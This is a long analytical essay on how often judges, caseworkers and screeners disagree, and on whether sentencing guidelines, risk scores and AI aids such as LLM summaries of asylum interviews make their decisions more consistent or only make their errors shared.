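If the law requires a grant in 20% of the cases before the court of seven, permits either result in another 20%, and requires a refusal in the remaining 60%, a judge who never errs would grant between 20% and 40% of cases. The judge who grants only 10% must therefore be wrong in at least 10% of cases. The judges who grant 50% and 60% must be wrong in at least 10% and 20%, respectively. The other four might never be wrong. The average error rate across all seven judges is therefore at least 5.7%.

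Nobody knows how often the law really requires a grant, so Fischman considers every possible value and keeps the one that produces the fewest errors. Repeating this for each assumed share of indeterminate cases gives what he calls the indeterminacy-error curve. For the court of seven, his formula gives these points on the curve:

| Assumed share of indeterminate cases | Smallest possible share of wrong decisions |
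|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

If every case has one right answer, this court decides at least 12.9% of its cases wrongly. The strictest and most lenient judges' grant rates are 50 percentage points apart, so if the judges never err, at least half the cases have no single right answer.

The true error rate could be far higher. If every case has one right answer, up to 87% of decisions could be wrong given these grant rates. Fischman considers such a high figure implausible in most courts, though it could occur where the law is out of date or the system is unjust.

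The smallest possible error rate also falls whenever the spread narrows, even if the actual error rate doesn't. In the benefits office whose officers went from granting 20% and 50% of claims to granting 34% and 36%, the smallest possible rate drops from 15% to 1% if every claim has one right answer, but the officers may be making more mistakes than before.

Fischman suggests that researchers could lower the upper limit by assuming that a decision is right if most or all judges would make it. This assumption is fairly reasonable if the judges reach their views independently. It is dangerous in an office where everyone uses the same aid, because officers who accept a wrong recommendation will be almost unanimous, and researchers would then count their mistake as the right answer.

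### Chinese asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied these methods to 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought before the New York immigration court in 2003. Among the judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted 2% and another 89%, with the rest spread fairly evenly between them.

He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals. Applicants were more likely to give up if their judge seldom granted asylum, so leaving out those claims would have made the strictest judges look more lenient. An agency studying an aid's effect needs to make the same check, in case the aid changes how many people withdraw.

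Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. To maintain that the judges made no mistakes at all, one would have to regard 84% of the claims as indeterminate. (This is slightly less than the 87-point gap between the two extreme judges, because Fischman allows for luck.)

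How an agency should respond to disagreement depends partly on whether it comes from error or indeterminacy. Better training and closer review on appeal can correct mistakes in cases that have a right answer. But where the law permits either result, Fischman sees less reason to prefer an appeal judge's choice to the original judge's. Legomsky, who believes that many asylum cases are indeterminate, expected only marginal improvements from such reforms. Similarly, a decision aid can prevent unequal treatment in an indeterminate case by leading every officer to the same result, but there is no mistake for it to correct.

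### When reviewers share their mistakes

Organisations often have several people review the same decision, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose three reviewers each err in 20% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three err in 0.8% of cases and exactly two err in 9.6%, so the majority is wrong in 10.4%. If they always err in the same cases, perhaps because they all accept the same aid's recommendations, the majority is wrong in 20%, as often as a single reviewer would be.

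The table adds an intermediate possibility, in which the reviewers copy the aid in a random half of the cases and judge the rest independently. The aid is also wrong 20% of the time, so each reviewer's error rate is the same in every row.

| How the reviewers decide | Majority is wrong | All three agree | Unanimous decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
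| Copy the aid in half the cases | 15.2% | 76% | 13.7% |
| Copy the aid in every case | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The more often reviewers copy the aid, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the decision is correct. A manager would be right to trust a unanimous decision from independent reviewers. If the reviewers copy the aid half the time, one unanimous decision in seven would be wrong.

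Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of reviewers, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. The value of r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err in the same cases. In the middle row of the table, r is 0.5, so the three reviewers count as 1.5 independent reviewers.

The formula follows from defining the effective number as the number of independent reviewers whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. If a single reviewer's errors have variance v, the average error of n independent reviewers has variance v/n. Correlation r between reviewers' errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each reviewer shares some error with the n − 1 others.

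Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reviewers. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. With r at 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

Reviewers can make the same errors while still using their own judgment. In the earlier example of an office that checks its aid, each officer independently missed half of the aid's ten errors. The correlation between two such officers' errors is about 0.47, because they go wrong only where the aid does, but they make far fewer mistakes than they did without it. So if an agency finds a higher correlation after introducing an aid, it has learned that its officers now make more of their mistakes together, but not that they have stopped judging cases for themselves.

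### What researchers have measured

The clearest measurements of shared error come from AI models that grade text or other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but Kohli calculated that it would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single model did almost exactly as well as the majority. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors.

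People share errors too, even without an aid. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on this kind of question. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but some cases do mislead almost everyone. An agency therefore can't assume that its officers' errors were independent before the aid arrived. It has to measure the correlation between those errors both before and after.

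A panel with a higher effective number of judges can also make worse decisions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared a panel of ten AI judges, built from five small models with two sets of instructions each, with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On the same 400 questions, the ten were equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges and the three to only 1.4. The leading models tended to make mistakes on the same questions, but they made few. Their majority chose the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority of the ten, counting ties as wrong.

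The effective number can even improve while decisions get worse. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered part of the answer key so that the wrong majorities depended heavily on a group of judges with a shared weakness. After they altered 20% of the answers, the effective number, calculated from the judges' votes, rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the decisions supported by at least three quarters of the judges were right.

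Shared errors can also mislead an agency that is testing an aid. If ten reviewers each assess the same 100 cases, the agency has 1,000 assessments but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between pairs of systems, one system appeared significantly better when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each case once.

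An agency needs cases whose right answers it knows to calculate the correlation between its officers' errors. It may not need many, since Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions. But the models were wrong on roughly a third of those questions, and an agency whose officers err less often would need a larger sample to see enough mistakes.

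## How does a decision aid make people agree?

When officers start making the same mistakes after they begin using an aid, their agency still has to find out how the aid affected them. It may have given them facts they lacked, or shown them an answer that pulled their own estimates towards it. It may have protected them from blame if they followed it, or made it harder to depart from it. It may also have selected the evidence they read. Any of these can increase agreement, but they affect the officers' own judgment very differently, and most aids work in several of these ways at once.

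### Better information

Two officers check whether claimants' employment letters are forged. The first believes a tenth of such letters are forged, and the second believes half are. Both notice the same warning sign in a letter, one that is three times as common in forged letters as in genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds of forgery by three. The first officer goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, a 25% chance of forgery. The second goes from even odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. If the office rejects letters that are more likely forged than not, the first officer will accept the letter and the second will reject it.

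An aid now tells both officers that 20% of letters turn out to be forged. Both start from odds of 1 to 4, reach 3 to 4, or about 43%, and accept the letter. They have become more consistent rather than more deferential, because each still examines the letter, and a sign ten times as common in forgeries as in genuine letters would lead both to reject it. They should also agree more often on letters on which the aid makes no recommendation, and for some time after the agency withdraws the aid, because they remember the figure. But if the figure is wrong, both will err in the same direction.

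Real aids often supply such information in a coarser form. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011 the officer could also report a risk label based on a checklist. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), another pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Scores of 0 to 5 were labelled low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges heard the label but not the score.

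Defendants who score 5 and 6 pose almost the same risk, but Albright estimates that the label "low" instead of "moderate" at this boundary made judges 9.9 percentage points more likely to release someone without money bail. The labels exaggerated this one-point difference and hid the seven-point difference between scores of 6 and 13, which are both "moderate". Judges who rely on such labels may agree more partly because they can no longer see how the defendants differ.

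### Anchoring on a displayed answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested it on 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and experts' estimates vary widely. The participants first worked without AI. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with predictions from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

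The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average of their own first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it.

These weights imply that disagreement falls whether or not the AI is right. Suppose two experts first estimate 20% and 60%, and the AI's figure is 50%. Their final estimates would be 33% and 55%, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 22. If the AI's figure were 90%, they would end up at about 51% and 73%, still 22 points apart. Changing the AI's figure moves both final estimates by the same amount, so how much the gap narrows depends only on the weight the experts give their own estimates. Rosbach and colleagues did not report how far the experts disagreed, so this narrowing is an inference from the weights.

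The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A second look at an image tends to bring an expert's judgement closer to the truth, so an expert who ignored the AI would still tend to move towards its prediction when that prediction was roughly right. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the second look alone.

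The same problem affects a more encouraging result. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and only 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised good advice, but the first group also includes many cases in which an expert's first estimate was unusually poor and would have improved anyway.

The average error fell overall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and the AI did more harm than good when experts judged whether samples met that threshold. They switched their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The countdown made such mistakes larger, with an average error of 28 points instead of 19, but not more common.

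Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years' experience to over fifteen. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. An aid like this should therefore bring newcomers' estimates closer together than veterans', although only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more.

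Even with anchoring this strong, an expert's own judgment usually determines the decision. If her own estimate is 40%, she would still end up above the 25% threshold unless the AI's figure was below about 7%. Giving equal weight to an independent adviser who is as good as you are is also sensible. The danger is that people seem to give some weight even to poor advice, and more when they are in a hurry.

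### Protection from blame

A judge who releases a defendant without money bail looks mistaken if the defendant then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. A judge who jails someone faces less risk of looking mistaken, since nobody can find out what that person would have done if free. Albright argues that a recommendation to release makes the lenient choice safer because the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation.

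Agencies usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so researchers can't separate their effects, but Kentucky introduced them at different times. In June 2011, when judges already had access to the risk labels, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone labelled low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the labels. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

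The judges already knew the label, so this recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations mattered only for the information they contain. Using about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law. In the group with the recommendation, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%.

Some of the 15 points might reflect new information, because judges could decide without hearing the label before the law but had to consider it afterwards. To find out how often judges had used the labels before, Albright looked again at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label shifted decisions there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label influenced all judges equally once they heard it, they had been using it in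 about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stopped applying. After the law, those just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because of the label and partly because defendants above the boundary more often had felony convictions. The recommendation could therefore have added at most 6.2 points, or 4.6 if judges newly hearing the label had the largest plausible effect. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions near the boundary by about 30% to 40%.

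A second check supports this. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so judges hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Judges released 66% of these defendants without money bail before the law, and that share also rose by about 15 points after it.

The study shows convincingly that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. The evidence that it worked by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright inferred this and did not measure it. Judges could also have anchored on the recommended answer, respected the legislature's wishes or avoided the minor effort of giving a reason. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Better evidence would be that the recommendation had a larger effect on judges soon to face re-election.

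The study also does not show that the judges agreed more often. They still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. If two judges each release 31% of defendants, they can disagree on at most 62% of them. If each releases 46%, that maximum rises to 92%. A recommendation that people follow only some of the time can therefore leave more room for disagreement than no recommendation.

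If all the judges had followed the recommendation, they would have agreed on a policy that the legislature chose. That policy recommended release for scores below 14, but Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended it only for scores below 4.

### A penalty for departing

An override in Kentucky cost a judge a few words on the phone. In some Chinese courts it costs considerably more.

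*Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) describes China's official policy of that name. The Supreme People's Court wants judges to apply the same standards as in earlier decisions by their own court and higher courts. It requires them to search for similar cases before they rule, and it expects AI to make this practical. The stated aims are consistent standards and effective supervision of trials. The argument for consistency is good, and it resembles Frankel's argument against unequal sentences in the United States. A search may also find a ruling that the judge would have overlooked. If she then decides for herself whether that ruling fits her case, the search has worked by improving her information.

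But many courts go further, according to Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and documents. Their software flags a draft judgment that differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before proceeding. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Luo finds that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents that support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts whole opinions.

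Luo describes how the pressure works but gives no figures on how often the alerts appear, how often judges depart from them or whether judgments have become more uniform. We therefore can't tell from this account how strong the pressure is.

A penalty for departing from the software's prediction need not change what a judge thinks. Suppose the software predicts a two-year sentence and the judge believes the defendant deserves eighteen months. She will give the shorter sentence only if the six-month difference matters more to her than the trouble of explaining it to her superiors. Small differences therefore disappear first, whether arbitrary or well founded. If researchers asked the same judges anonymously what sentence they thought right, the old disagreement should reappear.

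Court records might also show the penalty at work. Departures should become rarer as soon as the requirement begins, even though judges have learned nothing new about their cases. If the software allows a range of sentences, many sentences should fall just inside its limits. The range could also shrink over time, because the software will compare future drafts with precedents set by judges who conformed.

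Requiring written reasons that an appeal court can examine may stop careless departures from the recommendation. But if only judges who depart from it have to give reasons, careless agreement goes unexamined. A court could correct this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the judge accepted the recommendation.

### A summary that everyone reads

An aid can produce agreement without recommending anything. Suppose an asylum applicant mentions a death threat once in a long interview, and caseworkers would grant the claim if they noticed it and refuse it otherwise. If each caseworker who reads the transcript independently has a 70% chance of noticing, two caseworkers will disagree 42% of the time. If both rely on a summary that includes the threat, they will always agree to grant the claim. If the summary omits it, they will always agree to refuse. Someone would have to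 check the transcript to find out whether the summary had left out the threat.

The UK Home Office gave all its asylum caseworkers a tool of this kind in April 2026. It uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. That month the responsible minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the tool is an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide an asylum claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that the tool writes what a caseworker reads before deciding, so it can influence the result even though a person signs the decision. They add that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries, although they are the people most likely to notice an important omission.

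The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot that came before the rollout. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

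This is weak evidence that the summaries do no harm. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show how caseworkers respond to a bad one. Interviews cannot rule out harm either, since a caseworker who relies on a summary won't know what it left out. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check.

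Errors appear to have been more common since the rollout. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures don't explain the other 19. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%.

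However, the two rates come from different tests. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. In the newer checks, a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores poorly on factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but it cannot fail on that score alone. The 22% may therefore not include the kind of error that makes caseworkers agree on the wrong result.

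Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) puts the share of summaries checked between April and July at 0.3%. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its findings come from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and Illingworth reaches a similar percentage by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases it handles each month.

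How much harm a bad summary does depends on whether caseworkers still read the transcript. Ministers say they do, but Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers need not check the summary against it. The Home Office's figures imply that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the original. The figures would also fit caseworkers reading the transcript faster, since some in the pilot used the summary as a refresher, and people may read a long document more quickly once they know what it is about.

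A second British agency, the Disclosure and Barring Service, has tried to make its AI summaries easier to check. The service decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. According to Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026), it now attaches a summary to each case that arrives through its online portal, with a citation for every point. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for the first look at around 1,200 cases a month. The citations help a caseworker verify what the summary contains, but not find what it omits. The tool's automated checks don't help with omissions either, because they test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved, not whether it retrieved the right ones. In its public record, the service lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk and proposes to address it through training,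 compulsory review of the source documents and quality checks, but it has not published an accuracy figure.

Neither agency has published evidence on whether its caseworkers now agree more often. In a study that gives several caseworkers the same file, summaries could increase disagreement if the software wrote a new one for each reader, because language models can summarise the same text differently each time.

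### What to look for in the data

Rosbach and colleagues observed the partial shift towards a displayed answer, and Albright observed the jump at the cutoff where a recommendation begins. Most of the other traces in this table are predictions that an agency would have to test.

| How the aid produces agreement | Effect on the decider's own judgment | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Still decides the case, from a better starting point | Decisions continue to vary with the evidence in the file. Agreement also rises where the aid recommends nothing, and lasts for a while after the agency withdraws it. |
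| Anchoring on a displayed answer | Counts for less, but can still change the result | Answers move part of the way towards the aid's, even when it is wrong. The shift is larger under time pressure and among newcomers. |
| Protection from blame | View of the case stays the same, but the recommended choice feels safer | Decisions jump where the recommendation begins, even if deciders already had the information behind it. The effect is larger where mistakes become public. |
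| Penalty for departing | May survive in private without affecting the result | Departures fall when the penalty begins, and decisions cluster just inside the permitted range. Anonymous answers still differ. |
| Shared summary | Works normally, but on incomplete evidence | There are no overrides to count. Deciders miss the same facts, and people who read the full file reach different results. |

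## Did disagreement fall when guidelines and algorithms were introduced?

Agencies often justify guidelines and risk scores by promising more consistent decisions, but few researchers have checked whether people disagreed less after agencies introduced them. The fullest evidence comes from the US federal sentencing guidelines, which judges had to follow from November 1987 until the Supreme Court made them advisory in January 2005. Researchers could therefore compare judges before, during and after the mandatory period.

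### Sentences before and after the guidelines

The guidelines center on a grid with 258 boxes. A judge scores the seriousness of the crime on one axis and the offender's criminal record on the other, and the box where the two meet gives a range of sentences. The top of each range is 25% above the bottom, for example 100 to 125 months. Judges could go below the range if the prosecutor confirmed that the defendant had helped to prosecute others. They could also go above or below it if the case had an unusual feature that the guidelines did not adequately cover.

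Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges in 26 federal court offices that assigned cases at random. The average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 and about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The difference fell less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence rose from 29 to 35 months.

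Anderson and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for chance variation in each judge's average, and found a fall well beyond what chance would explain. The fall remained when they adjusted for the growing share of drug cases. When they followed the same judges over time, the gap fell from 17–18% to 8–13%, depending on the years compared. Their most cautious comparison left out 1988 as a year of transition and showed a fall from about 17% to 13%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

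The guidelines may not have caused the whole fall. They applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, so they covered only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, yet the gap had already narrowed among cases filed in those years. Congress had also passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. Their preliminary results by type of crime are consistent with this, because the fall was concentrated in drug, violent and weapons cases, where many of the new minimums applied.

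Other studies from the period gave mixed results. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, also concluded that the guidelines had modestly reduced differences between judges. The identity of the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. But that share can fall even if judges differ as much as ever. For example, if new laws double the total variation by setting more widely spaced sentences for different crimes, the judges' share halves. Anderson and colleagues also cite two smaller studies of three court districts each. Joel Waldfogel found that differences grew in two of his districts. Abigail Payne found that they shrank for drug crimes in all three of hers, but for property crimes in only one.

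The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, reported in 1991 that they had reduced disparity. It grouped cases by the factors the guidelines treat as relevant and checked whether sentences within each group had become more alike. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this shows only that judges were following the guidelines. An agency would make the same mistake if it counted two claims as similar whenever its new AI aid gave them the same score.

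All the comparisons between judges measure the spread of their averages, which misses most of the disagreement found in the 1974 experiment with 50 judges. The guidelines may therefore have reduced disagreement about individual defendants by much more than the fall from 17% to 11% suggests. If two judges put a defendant in the same box and neither departed from the range, one sentence could be at most 25% longer than the other, a far smaller gap than in 1974. Only a repeat of that experiment under the guidelines could have shown how much of this disagreement disappeared.

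### Discretion moved to prosecutors

A sentencing grid makes judges more alike, but the sentence still depends on the facts and charges that other officials supply. Anderson and colleagues warn that the guidelines gave prosecutors, probation officers and the police more influence over sentences, and that these officials also differ from one another. One prosecutor may choose a charge with a ten-year minimum, while another would charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five years. In a drug investigation, an undercover agent often decides how much to buy, and that quantity helps set the sentence.

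Practices varied widely between prosecutors' offices. In 1994, judges gave reduced sentences for helping the prosecution to 8.5% of defendants in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. A judge could grant this reduction only if the prosecutor asked for it, and in Connecticut a committee had to approve each request.

Before the guidelines, a judge who thought a charge too harsh could make up for it with a lighter sentence. Parole boards, which had their own guidelines, could also even out the time prisoners served, but the law that created the sentencing guidelines abolished parole. Because Anderson and colleagues measured announced sentences rather than time served, they may have overstated how much the reform reduced differences in the time prisoners spent in prison.

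An AI aid can move discretion in the same way. Suppose a benefits aid treats "resigned" and "resigned for health reasons" differently, and a clerk chooses between them after a short phone call. The officers who decide the claims might then agree almost perfectly, even though the result depends on which clerk took the call. An agency that compared only its officers' decisions would miss the variation among clerks.

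### When the rules became advice

Judges might have given similar sentences under the guidelines because the guidelines had persuaded them about what crimes deserve, or because they had no choice. The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* helped to show which explanation was right, because it made the guidelines advisory. If judges had been persuaded, they should have kept agreeing afterward. Two decisions in 2007 gave them more freedom by limiting how closely appeal courts could examine a sentence outside the guideline range and by letting judges depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with their policy.

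Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used the random assignment of cases to compare judges, with records on more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, which means harsher than roughly five colleagues out of six, added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions.

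If judges' severity follows a bell curve, these figures imply that two typical judges differed by about 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6 months after 2007. The later gap is wider than the 4.9 months Anderson and colleagues estimated for the years before the guidelines. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods, and longer sentences overall would produce larger gaps in months.

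Much of the earlier agreement therefore seems to have depended on compulsion. This fits a 2010 survey in which 75% of federal trial judges preferred the advisory system and only 3% wanted the mandatory one back. But compulsion was not the only reason judges followed the guidelines. Yang cites earlier research on ten judges in Boston, some of whom sentenced below the range about 16% of the time both before and after *Booker*, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. The judges whose rate stayed the same may have agreed with the guidelines or grown used to them.

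Yang also links part of the increase to differences between judges of different backgrounds, and another part to prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums, which still bound judges after the guidelines became advisory.

The evidence on most other written rules is weaker. The vocational grid for disability claims was also meant to make decisions more consistent. Disability judges still differed widely in 2017, but we can't tell whether the grid reduced disagreement because there is no comparable estimate from before it was introduced.

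### A direct test in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of possible child neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. Since December 2016 they have all seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts, from public records, the chance that someone will report the family again or that the county will take a child into care. If the predicted risk of a child being taken into care is very high, the screener sees a notice that investigation is the default, though staff can still decide against it.

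Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tested whether the tool made screeners more consistent. They expected it to, because every screener would see the same score for the same family. They compared 19 months before the tool with the 18 months after its full introduction, and limited this test to the 11 screeners who handled at least 350 referrals in each period. These screeners handled about two thirds of the children in the study.

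For each screener, the evaluators estimated the share of children that person would have sent for investigation if all screeners had received the same mix of cases. They did the same for two measures of accuracy, then checked whether the 11 screeners' estimates were closer together after the tool was introduced. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates in percentage points, so a smaller number means the screeners were more alike. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true spread had stayed the same.

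| Measure for each screener | Before the tool | After the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children sent for investigation | 3.97 | 3.52 | 0.67 |
| Of those investigated, share who needed further action or whom someone reported again within two months | 2.22 | 3.06 | 0.38 |
| Of those not investigated, share whom nobody reported again within two months | 1.43 | 2.09 | 0.30 |

The screeners' investigation rates moved slightly closer together and their accuracy moved slightly further apart, but chance could easily explain all three changes. The evaluation's text says the second measure became less varied, but its table shows an increase. The evaluators repeated the test for separate age and racial groups, making 21 tests in all. Only one result was significant, and it showed screeners growing less alike, but chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests.

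Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that this part of their study had the least power to detect a change. With 11 screeners in each period, the spread in investigation rates would have had to fall by almost half, from 4 percentage points to about 2, to be statistically significant. The tool also had little spread to remove, because most screeners would have sent between 45% and 53% of children for investigation to begin with. Even with similar rates, they could have disagreed about many individual families.

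Other figures in the evaluation suggest that the screeners did change, but in different directions. The share of children sent for investigation rose by about 7 percentage points for one screener and fell by 6 for another. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between screeners' rates before and after the tool was introduced. Among federal judges before the sentencing guidelines, the equivalent correlation over two years was at least 0.7. The estimate for screeners is very uncertain because there were only 11 of them, but it illustrates how the spread can stay much the same while individuals change position within it.

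The evaluators could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes that the county made at the same time. Screeners had previously gathered information for a supervisor, who decided. Under the new procedure, screeners made a recommendation, but the supervisor still made the final decision. This change could have made screeners' personal habits matter more, which could have hidden a gain in consistency due to the score. The county also stopped requiring a home visit for every household with a child aged 4 to 6.

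The choice of screeners may have hidden a change in the opposite direction. Before the tool, the 11 screeners as a group and the rest of the staff both sent 48% of children for investigation. Afterwards, the 11 sent 53% and the others 36%. These figures are unadjusted, and the others include people who left before the tool arrived and people who joined afterwards. But the figures suggest that by 2018 a family's chance of an investigation may have depended more than before on who answered the phone.

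Unequal reliance on the score could produce such a split. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, reports that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a case for investigation, even when the score and the other recorded facts were the same. Junior workers also followed the scores more closely than seniors who had made these decisions before the tool existed. When junior workers rely on a tool more than senior workers do, it can make the junior workers agree more with one another but less with the senior ones.

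The county's decisions became slightly more accurate by one measure. After adjusting for the mix of cases, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the share of investigated children who needed further action or were soon reported again rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Accuracy for children whom the county did not investigate may have fallen by about one percentage point. An aid can therefore improve some decisions without measurably reducing disagreement among the people who make them.

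A later study by Rittenhouse found that the same tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Agencies sometimes call this consistency too, but narrower racial gaps don't show that screeners agree with each other, because two screeners who each treat Black and white families alike can still disagree about most families.

### Judges who follow a tool unevenly

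Whether advice makes people more alike depends on how much each of them follows it. Suppose two judges would each release the same 50 of 100 defendants, and a tool recommends release for those 50 and 30 more. If one judge adopts every recommendation and the other ignores the tool, they will disagree on 30 defendants after agreeing on all 100. But if a strict judge follows the tool and a lenient one ignores it, the same advice can bring their decisions closer together.

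Judges vary widely in how often they follow such advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND report, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) studied judges who decide whether to hold people before trial. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. If a judge from each group saw the same defendants, they would disagree on at least 30% of those the tool recommended releasing.

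The judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to a defendant's criminal record or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and local area also helped predict how often they followed the tool, but half the variation between judges remained unexplained. Because all these judges already had the tool, the figures cannot show whether they differed more before they had it.

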